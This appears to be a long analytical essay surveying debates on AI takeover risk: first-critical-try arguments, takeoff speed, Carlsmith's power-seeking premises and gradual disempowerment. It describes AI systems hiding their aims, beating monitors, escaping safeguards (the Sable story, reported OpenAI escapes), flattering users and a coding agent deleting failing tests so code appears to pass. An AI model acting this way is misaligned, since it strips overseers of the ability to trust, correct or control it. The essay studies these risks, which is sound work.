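Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, give a reply that doesn't depend on how fast AI improves. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they divide the development of AI into the period before it could kill everyone if it tried and the period after. They argue that developers can test their methods only in the first period, but the methods have to work in the second, when a failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

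A passage from the book's website, which a commenter copied into the discussion under Barak's post, explains the difficulty with an example. Suppose you are considering making your co-worker Bob dictator of your country, and you first try him out as mock dictator of your town. He behaves well, but the townspeople can still beat him up and refuse him the job, so you learn little from the trial about what he would do if he had an army and could intimidate parliament.

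Unlike the treacherous turn, this argument doesn't require Bob to be lying. He may sincerely intend to rule well and change his mind once he commands the army. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that researchers might one day read an AI's mind and predict how it would behave with real power. But the prediction would rest on a theory of how minds change as they become more capable, and nobody could test that theory fully until an AI had that power.

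Lessons can also stop working without any change in an AI's aims. In a discussion of the book, one commenter imagines a monitor that reads an earnest model's reasoning and takes every sentence literally. As the model gradually picks up sarcasm, the monitor no longer interprets the reasoning correctly.

None of this proves that the lessons will fail. Another commenter pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, because few of the countless differences between the two places affect it. People have to examine a particular safety method to know whether the difference between a weak AI and a dangerous one affects it.

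In a remark that MacAskill later quoted, Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that people have to get alignment (giving an AI the aims its makers intend) right on the first "critical" try. But unlike Yudkowsky, he thought they could learn something from failures before it.

The difference is large, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose developers who had learned nothing would have a 50 percent chance of failing on the critical try. Each earlier failure teaches them something that would cut the chance by 40 percent if it applied fully, but only a share *t* of each lesson carries over. After *m* lessons, the chance of failure is

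0.5 × (1 − 0.4*t*)^*m*

| Lessons before the critical try | Everything carries over | Half carries over | Nothing carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4% | 16% | 50% |
| 20 | Under 0.01% | 0.6% | 50% |

Slower progress gives people more lessons, which helps enormously if even half of each lesson carries over to later systems, but not if none of it does. Smaller steps should also increase the share that carries over, because each system resembles the one before it. Barak emphasises this second benefit. He expects developers to learn from the problems of many generations of models and apply the lessons to the next, without ever having to go straight from a chatbot that gives away a drug recipe to an AI that can conquer the world.

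A slow rise might even lead to a failed takeover attempt. The machine that expected to get 30 percent of what it wants by cooperating gains from an attempt once its chance of success passes 30 percent. If that chance climbs slowly, and the machine expects its owners to replace it soon with a model with other aims, it does best to try at that point. It would fail about seven times in ten, and a failure would give people a very clear warning. But if it expects later models to share its aims, it can leave the attempt to a successor with a 95 percent chance of success. Barak thinks it unlikely that a model would care only about a takeover and lie in wait for a later generation to carry it out. A commenter replied by asking him to suppose that all scheming AIs were perfectly allied.

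### Yudkowsky and Christiano in 2021

In late 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano argued in an online chat about Christiano's essay "Takeoff speeds", which Yudkowsky had commented on line by line. Christiano had written that a slow takeoff means AI affects the world more, and sooner, because people get useful AI before superintelligence. Yudkowsky called this framing "disingenuous" because people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect the large effects to come at a later calendar date.

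Much of the argument was about how well companies spot opportunities. Christiano reasoned that if a slightly better AI would be worth trillions of dollars, investors would already have invested heavily in slightly worse versions, making progress more gradual. Yudkowsky thought companies often miss valuable ideas for years, so a single discovery could still bring a large jump. He also doubted that the four-year doubling of economic output would happen, because regulation keeps new technology out of much of the economy, including housing and medicine. Output might therefore grow at its usual rate until shortly before the world ended.

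They also disagreed about what to learn from human evolution. Human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, yet humans have traveled to the moon. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a modest change in a mind can have enormous consequences. Christiano replied in his essay that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to produce technology, so it isn't surprising that this ability went undeveloped for so long. AI companies deliberately look for useful abilities, so he thought they were less likely to miss such an important one.

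Smooth progress in one measure can produce a jump in another, so each of them could be partly right. If a plan has twenty steps and all of them have to succeed, an AI that manages each step 80 percent of the time completes the plan about 1 percent of the time. At 90 percent per step, it completes the plan 12 percent of the time, and at 99 percent, 82 percent of the time. Someone who counted only completed plans would see almost no progress and then a large jump, even if the success rate on single steps had improved steadily.

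Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a forecast they disagreed on, but they found one. Christiano gave an 8 percent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. On this evidence alone, someone who had trusted the two equally should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one. But the result concerns how soon an ability arrives, and a reader could accept Yudkowsky's view of that and still expect developers to learn from each model along the way.

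### What self-improvement was for

In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022), Soares and Bensinger explain why Yudkowsky's institute wrote so much about self-improvement if danger doesn't require a sudden jump. They say the institute was arguing with people who thought that human-level AI was impossible, or that AI would never get far beyond human ability. Self-improvement was a simple way to show that AI could surpass it by a wide margin. They write that the "weighty conclusion" was never that people should expect a seed AI.

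They then allow that the first dangerous AI might not improve itself much. If its mind is a complicated mess, it might work out how to build lethal nanotechnology before it understands its own mind well enough to change it. Soares added in the discussion that self-improvement would be harder to start for a huge, opaque model than for a small, clean program, so it might not matter until after the most dangerous period.

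A commenter disputed the history. In about 2006, the Singularity Institute said on its website that it intended to build a seed AI, and in the 2011 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky jokingly renamed it the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosions". The commenter has the stronger case here, since the institute planned to build self-improving AI as well as arguing about it. Soares and Bensinger themselves say that a seed AI was Yudkowsky's top guess before neural networks became the dominant approach. But an account that simplifies the past can still be right about the logic, and the first-try argument includes no claim about self-improvement.

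Christiano replied that the post still missed his main disagreement. Improving AI is one job among many, and he saw no reason to expect AI to become superb at it while remaining poor at most others. He guessed that AI would surpass people at 15 to 60 percent of tasks before it surpassed them at AI research, though he said he had made up the range. He also thought the improvements would look like ordinary research, which companies can copy from each other.

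Progress since 2022 looks more like Christiano's description. Models write code with much the same tools people use, and METR found researchers and AI speeding up progress together, with no sign that a program had crossed a threshold on its own. This is evidence that capabilities are rising visibly, but it doesn't show how much of what people learn from weaker systems will still apply to the most capable ones.

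### The dispute over the 2025 book

In *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine *Asterisk* in September 2025, Collier argued that the book depends on fast takeoff but hardly defends it. She wrote that fast takeoff gets two sentences in the introduction, yet without it people would have "more than one shot at the goal". She reported that Yudkowsky had told her he did not think his arguments depended on fast takeoff, but she disagreed.

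Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, responded in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) to an earlier version of the review, in which Collier had called an intelligence explosion "load-bearing for everything that follows". Harms replied that most of the book's claims have nothing to do with speed, including the claims that AI minds are alien and that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek power. He compared superintelligence to an asteroid detected so recently that people have only one chance to deflect it, even though they already have some spacecraft and a lot of relevant knowledge.

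Collier and Harms disagree partly about what counts as a shot. Collier counts every attempt to control a capable AI, while Harms counts only an attempt with an AI that could take over the world. Harms calls the earlier attempts practice on related and probably easier goals. He agrees that this practice is useful and wants people to have much more of it.

Collier replied in the comments. She accepted that "FOOM" had been the wrong word and withdrew the claim in that form, but maintained that the book's argument still depends on a radical break between the first dangerous AI and everything before it. As evidence, she cited the book's central story, in which a company called Galvanic runs its new model, Sable, for sixteen hours overnight on 200,000 chips. During the run, Sable finds a way to make itself more capable and to get round its training, and within months it has taken over the world.

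Harms had used the same story to argue the opposite. He wrote that the story deliberately limits Sable's self-improvement until after Sable has won, to show that the argument does not need an intelligence explosion. A commenter added that the technical advances behind Sable were no more dramatic than those between one real generation of OpenAI's models and the next, which included web search and other tools, training on long chains of reasoning, and data written by other models.

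Sable's improvement may well be of an ordinary size, but the sequence of events is much less ordinary, because Galvanic's safeguards go from apparently working to completely beaten in a single night. Yudkowsky and Soares could have written a version in which Sable's first three escape attempts fail and its developers study each one. That version would fit their argument about before and after equally well, but it would make the outcome look less certain. Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, similarly complained that people defending the book kept switching between claims about what will happen and claims about what would happen even if progress were gradual.

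Collier also objected to the book's certainty. She would have agreed if it had said that superintelligence has an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone. Harms conceded that the book doesn't prove that everyone will die, and said he would be surprised if a reader came away as confident as Yudkowsky without having started that way. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* makes the same complaint from inside the field, calling a takeover plausible but rejecting Yudkowsky's estimate of more than 98 percent.

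With those concessions, the two sides are closer than the titles suggest. Even without a sudden jump, there is still an argument for serious risk. To establish that disaster is nearly certain, Yudkowsky and Soares have to show that almost nothing developers learn from weaker systems will apply to stronger ones, or that developers will learn too little of what does apply.

*A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Rob Bensinger of MIRI, responds to MacAskill's criticism of the book. It says that MIRI considers today's safety work insufficient rather than irrelevant. In a comment under the reply, MacAskill asked how anyone could be so sure it is insufficient when the work would include help from AI systems close to human level. He pictures people aligning a system slightly weaker than themselves, then working with it to align the next, stronger one, and so on.

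If each handover in the chain has a 2 percent chance of passing on a serious flaw that nobody notices, the chance that at least one of ten handovers does so is about 18 percent. If the AI's help cuts the chance per handover to half a percent, the overall chance falls to about 5 percent. MacAskill puts the risk of an AI takeover at between 1 and 10 percent, so he isn't assuming that every handover will go well.

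His optimism also rests partly on a forecast about speed. He expects that once AI fully automates AI research, a year will bring as much progress as three to five years do now, though he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance to a much larger explosion. At four times the current rate, a six-month safety study would be as out of date when it appeared as a two-year study is today. Yet in his paper for Forethought, he expects that the world will by default have no time for slow trial and error. These positions are consistent only if AI developers can run their trials much faster than governments run theirs.

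Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, rejected the idea of a critical try. He compared AI to a programme of human genetic engineering in which each generation is slightly more able than the last. The engineered people would gradually come to hold most of the good jobs, wealth and government posts, but society would never face a single superhuman it had to get right the first time. A commenter replied that the argument applies only if some AI is at some point beyond anyone's control, and that Barnett was denying this premise. Another commenter thought that people could pass the point of no return long before any AI seized power, without any clear warning.

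### Whether people learn from the failures they see

A failure is useful only if somebody works out what went wrong. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), on the book's website, contrasts AI with spaceflight. In January 1967, a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts during a launch-pad rehearsal. Engineers understood every part of the spacecraft, so they could trace the fire to a probable cause in the wiring and redesign the cabin. Six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the moon succeeded.

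When an AI misbehaves, its developers usually retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, but they seldom find out why it happened. The website gives sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, as an example. It was still a problem in August 2025, months after highly publicised cases of psychosis and suicide among users.

Collier read the same record more hopefully. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for a journalist and showed overt hostility, but such hostility has since become very rare. She thought companies could have fixed most of the remaining problems with existing methods if they had prioritized them. Others in the discussion doubted that. One had watched an Anthropic coding agent ignore clear instructions several times in half an hour, and said such agents would delete a failing test so that the program appeared to pass. The user added that the agent was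 better than the previous version but still awful.

The two escapes at OpenAI in 2026 support both readings. The company noticed the second escape far sooner than the first, which is the kind of learning Barak expects, but it still failed to prevent that escape.

In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, Barak doubts that any safety method will work on future AI if it shows no sign of working on today's. A critic in the discussion of his later post turned this into a demand that companies, before going further, show they can get failures close to zero on tasks their models already understand, including never lying in their written reasoning and never deleting a user's code. A second critic warned against that target because a falling failure rate looks like progress whatever causes it. A drop in detected lying from 20 percent to 1 percent could mean that the model has become more honest or better at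 lying.

Small failures may also be less alarming than the danger they point to. According to the book's website, an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet. People may draw the wrong lesson from a failure. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies could argue that the world needed better AI to defend itself and that they should hurry to build it.

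The website's best evidence is the response to COVID-19. Biologists had warned for years about research that makes viruses more dangerous, and a laboratory leak was a possible cause of the pandemic. Millions of people died, yet by August 2025 governments had done little to restrict such research worldwide. These governments had locked down whole countries within weeks, so after a shock they can act quickly against the immediate harm while doing almost nothing about its possible source.

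Barak accepts that people may explain the failures away. He expects that if AI ends in disaster, people will have "had many shots and missed them all". If people are likely to get many chances, they should prepare to use them. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to and had their case ready. Yudkowsky and Soares use this example to argue that a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence, provided that people in several governments have planned for such a disaster before it happens.

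## Arguments that need neither secrecy nor speed

A country can plan for a disaster, watch it approach for years and still not act. Its companies may refuse to give up a profitable AI system, or its government may depend on the system too heavily to switch it off. If such obstacles are enough to prevent action, people could lose control even of AI that improves slowly and in public, and the case for AI risk does not depend on progress being too fast for people to respond.

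### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument stays close to the older ones because it still involves AI that seeks power. It concerns systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand how power over people would help those plans. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* sets out six premises about the period up to 2070 and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

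| Premise | Probability | This and all earlier premises |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
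| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith published the total of about 5 percent in April 2021. He called it unstable because low and high inputs gave totals from about 1 to 40 percent. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10 percent.

No premise in Carlsmith's argument mentions how quickly AI improves. He lists five features that people often assume a takeoff will have: speed, discontinuity, locality, explosive growth driven by AI's own work, and recursive self-improvement, by which he means only a particular system repeatedly improving itself. He thinks these features can make an important difference, but that serious risk can arise without them, so he assumes none of them.

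He doesn't assume that they are absent either. His 5 percent covers both fast and slow takeoffs, and the risk in a slow one could be lower. Slow progress should make the fifth premise much less likely, because people would have more time to contain the damage. If it halved that probability to 20 percent, the total would fall to about 2.6 percent. If a sudden jump made the fifth premise certain, the total would rise to about 13 percent. With these illustrative numbers, the risk is five times higher after a sudden jump than with slow progress, but it is present in both cases.

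The argument doesn't need one dominant AI either. In a shorter version of the report, Carlsmith compares building advanced AI to creating a second advanced species. Chimpanzees have almost no control over what happens to them, even though no single person or institution rules the world.

### Why people might use AI they don't trust

Carlsmith uses a story about chimpanzees to explain why people would use a system that might seek power. Scientists engineer chimpanzees that are cleverer than people and keep them in a laboratory, where they work for food and entertainment. The chimpanzees can design vaccines, cure cancer and plan military campaigns. During a pandemic, the pressure to use them would be intense, and politicians who refused their help would lose elections to politicians who accepted it. People could know from the start that giving the chimpanzees more work would also give them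 more opportunities to take power, and still use them.

Competition is the obstacle to correction in this account. A company that spends more on safety may fall behind one that spends less, and neither would suffer all the harm from a disaster. Suppose a hundred companies each release a system with an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Each may think the profit is worth the risk, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63 percent. Extra time may even make this worse. Carlsmith expects more companies and countries to learn how to build such systems over time unless someone prevents it.

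Carlsmith uses climate change as an example of a warning that wasn't enough. A scientist first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, national leaders began to hear about it in the late 1960s, and scientists began to reach a consensus in the 1980s. The problem was still growing when he wrote in 2021. He accepts that harm from AI could be more immediate and easier to trace to whoever caused it, which should bring a quicker response.

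People have also held back from some technologies. After serious accidents, the United States and other countries built far less nuclear power than they might have, and scientists have refrained from cloning people. Carlsmith thinks similar reactions to AI failures could well be enough to avert catastrophe. But giving up advanced AI could hurt a country much more than giving up cloning, because it might then lose a war to a rival.

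### Getting what people can measure

Christiano expected a gradual takeoff, as he had argued in "Takeoff speeds", and he was worried anyway. His essay *What failure looks like*, published in March 2019, describes two ways in which people could lose control. In the first, no AI has to want power:

1. Trial and error works well for any goal that people can measure quickly. A campaign can test which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it has no such test of whether Alice would help create the society Bob wants.
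2. Machine learning can try a huge number of strategies, so it helps with measurable goals far more than with the others.
3. Companies, police forces and legislatures use it to pursue substitutes for what people care about, such as profit or a low number of reported crimes.
4. The substitutes come apart from the real aims. Companies increase profits by manipulating customers and regulators, and the police create a false sense of security.
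5. People notice and correct the measures for a while. Eventually the work becomes too complicated for them and they hand it to AI, which again pursues something measurable.
6. Human intentions no longer determine where society is going.

Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report 600 of them. Extra patrols that prevented 100 burglaries would lower the number of reports to 540. A tedious online form that discouraged half of those 600 victims from reporting would lower it to 300 without preventing any burglaries. A system that judges policies by reported crime would choose the form over the patrols.

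If people measure success poorly, they can see the warning signs and mistake them for good news. In Christiano's account, people really do get richer for a while, and he doubts there would be a single point at which everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. The police eventually hide their failures, but his argument doesn't require anyone to hide how capable AI is or how fast it is improving.

Christiano expects countries that try to slow down AI to fall behind rapidly in wealth and military strength. Suppose two countries start equally rich. One restricts AI and grows by 3 percent a year, while the other grows by 10 percent. After ten years the second is almost twice as rich as the first. If AI let the second grow by 30 percent a year instead, it would be about ten times as rich. Faster progress therefore makes slowing down more expensive, even for a country that has plenty of time to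 decide.

### Systems that seek influence

In the second part of *What failure looks like*, some AI systems seek influence. Such a system has a reason to behave well, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, so training may keep it along with systems that only aim to do the job. Christiano doesn't know how often this would happen. If people respond by favouring systems that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best way to gain influence. Monitoring works only if the monitors can outthink the systems they watch, so eventually the monitors have to be AI systems as well, and they may also seek influence.

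Some systems would fail openly. For example, an automated company might take its customers' money and disappear. People would understand the general danger but find its size hard to judge, and a remedy might be expensive. If they handled small failures well, they might never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to pay for the remedy.

In Christiano's scenario, people after some years depend on AI so heavily that they could not recover if many systems failed together. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack sets off the first failures, which create unfamiliar conditions where other systems fail too. Influence-seeking systems then gain more by competing for control of the aftermath than by continuing to cooperate. Christiano also describes a quieter ending, in which military leaders give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it.

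Dependence prevents correction here because removing the systems would be very expensive even before the crisis. But this part of the essay's argument does require one kind of secrecy, hidden aims, since the dangerous systems behave well until good behaviour no longer serves those aims. The ending can also be very sudden, even though people had years to see their dependence growing.

### When institutions no longer need people

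The argument in "Gradual Disempowerment", a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, does not depend on a sudden catastrophe or on AI that plots to gain power. Kulveit summarizes it in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025): economies, states and cultures serve people mostly because they depend on people, so they will probably serve people less well if human thinking stops being useful to them.

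In *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique of such scenarios, Jedlička (2026) summarises how this would happen. In the economy, AI would replace workers and then the people who make business decisions. In culture, it would produce more and more of what people read and watch, and might exploit their weaknesses. In politics, it would run an efficient bureaucracy in which citizens have no real part.

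Suppose taxes on wages provide 70 percent of a government's income. A general strike would be ruinous, and the government would lose money whenever people were too ill or too poorly educated to work. If AI did nearly all the work and taxes on wages provided only 5 percent, the government would lose little income by neglecting its people or ignoring their strikes. People who had lost their wages would also have less money for political campaigns, so losing economic power would make them more likely to lose political power.

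*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar process inside institutions. Human deliberation looks slow and expensive beside AI, so officials hand over more decisions. As they get less practice at making decisions, they become worse at challenging the AI's, which makes the next handover look even more sensible. The paper concludes that the loss becomes irreversible. That conclusion needs more support, because people can often relearn a skill if they have a reason to and someone to teach them.

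*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) scores people's influence at a given time from 0 to 1, and separately estimates how likely they are to lose it permanently. A country could score 0.2 and still recover if its citizens had a realistic way to take back control of decisions. Without one, its ministers might keep their formal authority but have no effect on what happens.

Even a long warning can be too short if people grow more dependent on AI while they wait. Suppose the first sign comes 30 years before the point of no return, and taking decisions back from AI would take five years if people began at once. If the task never got harder, they could wait 25 years before starting. But if each year of waiting adds four years to the task, because more experts have retired and more services rely on AI, they have to start within five years. By then the task would take 25 years, which is all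 the time left.

### Small harms that add up

Kulveit and colleagues still assume that AI becomes better than people at most work. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes a route to catastrophe that doesn't require superintelligence. In her *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller harms build up and weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. She contrasts this with the *decisive* hypothesis, in which the catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine.

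Her example is set in 2040. Fake videos and propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible, criminals use insecure household devices to attack power grids, and governments watch nearly everyone. Automation has eliminated almost 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent control over 70 percent of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

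The harms are hard to correct partly because none of them looks existential alone, and different organisations deal with different harms. Kasirzadeh thinks superintelligence needs central controls like those on nuclear weapons. For accumulating harms, she recommends a network of bodies that watch different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system.

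She considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more closely connected, citing how COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a local crisis can become global, but economies and supply chains largely recovered, so it is weak evidence that a global crisis could be permanent.

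Speed also matters more to this argument than the word "accumulative" suggests. Suppose society can repair the damage from five serious disruptions a year. If AI causes four a year, nothing accumulates, however long this goes on. If it causes six, the backlog grows by one a year and reaches 20 after two decades. The harms can arrive slowly, as long as they arrive faster than people can repair them. In Kasirzadeh's example, companies automate jobs too quickly for workers to find new ones.

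### Time for law and politics

If people lose control over decades, they should have time to notice, argue and pass laws. Tom Davidson, who also modelled takeoff speeds, makes this objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of rough notes. He writes that by the time an AI takeover or a coup is obvious, it may be too late to respond, and whoever is behind it will resist. A gradual loss of control would be easier to understand as it happened, and people could use AI to help reverse it. He therefore suggests leaving much of the work on gradual disempowerment until later.

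Davidson also doubts that AI would end up with the money. People would lose their wages, but the profits would go to the companies' owners, who are human. If AI systems earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50 percent. He doesn't see why the few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies would let themselves lose power if honest AI advisers were warning them. He thinks that everyone losing power to well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either a misaligned AI causing a catastrophe or a few people taking nearly all power.

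This is a strong objection to the claim that all people will lose power, but most people could still lose it. Suppose a few thousand owners receive nearly all the income and no longer need anyone else's work. They would have no reason to correct the situation, even with plenty of time. A longer warning would not help, because the obstacle would be their concentrated power.

Davidson also tries to build the strongest version of the argument he criticises. In it, about twenty leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller firms compete for customers, who prefer AI that flatters them and hides bad news. People who insist on honest AI use it less, so they own a shrinking share of the economy. If they start with half of all wealth, and theirs grows by 5 percent a year while everyone else's grows by 15 percent, they own about 14 percent of the total after twenty years. He found this version more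 persuasive than he had expected, though it still worried him less than AI that seeks power.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, argue that writers on gradual disempowerment underestimate markets and democracy, which have helped liberal societies outlast similar predictions of crisis. Kulveit could accept that record but explain it differently, by saying that past governments eventually had to give way to their people because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If he is right, the record doesn't show what governments will do once they no longer need people for any of these roles. The record is much more reassuring if democracies succeeded mainly because voters could remove bad governments.

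Jedlička objects that the people in these scenarios hardly fight back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI use. The workers AI threatens now are often highly skilled, which may help them organise. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to take different paths, so people are less likely to lose control everywhere at once.

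He complains that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit include only feedback that makes matters worse. This slightly overstates the case against Kasirzadeh, who allows for temporary recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt, but they assume security forces equipped with AI would contain it. Christiano also expects people to demand reform, but thinks they would generally misdirect their demands because they could no longer work out what was going wrong.

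Resistance may fail, and Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers' effect was often short-lived. He also doesn't claim that resistance would make the transition safe. He thinks the worst disruption might come from conflict between people who live off AI and people who have lost their work to it, perhaps before AI is powerful enough to threaten anyone by itself.

### What faster progress would change

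Carlsmith thinks rapid progress would give people less experience of small failures and cause more upheaval overall. Christiano calls a fast takeoff "a key risk factor" and writes that he is scared "even if we have several years". The EU may need longer than that to bring its rules for high-risk AI into force, so his argument partly overlaps with the view that the risk depends on progress faster than people can respond. He expects that if takeoff were fast enough, much the same failures would occur inside a single laboratory, before AI had spread through the economy.

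Speed could help with alignment. Gradual disempowerment is most distinctive if AI is slightly misaligned and stays that way for years. Davidson points out that millions of AI systems, thinking more than a hundred times as fast as people, could work on alignment during those years. If they are honest enough to make some progress, each generation could help align the next, as MacAskill hopes. The misalignment may persist if the systems aim only to appear successful, though Davidson thinks people would probably notice.

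Faster progress would also give people less time to start undoing their dependence. In the example with 30 years of warning, they had to start within five years. If AI advanced three times as fast, leaving ten years of warning, they would have to start within one year. If their dependence also grew three times as fast, they would have less than five months to start.
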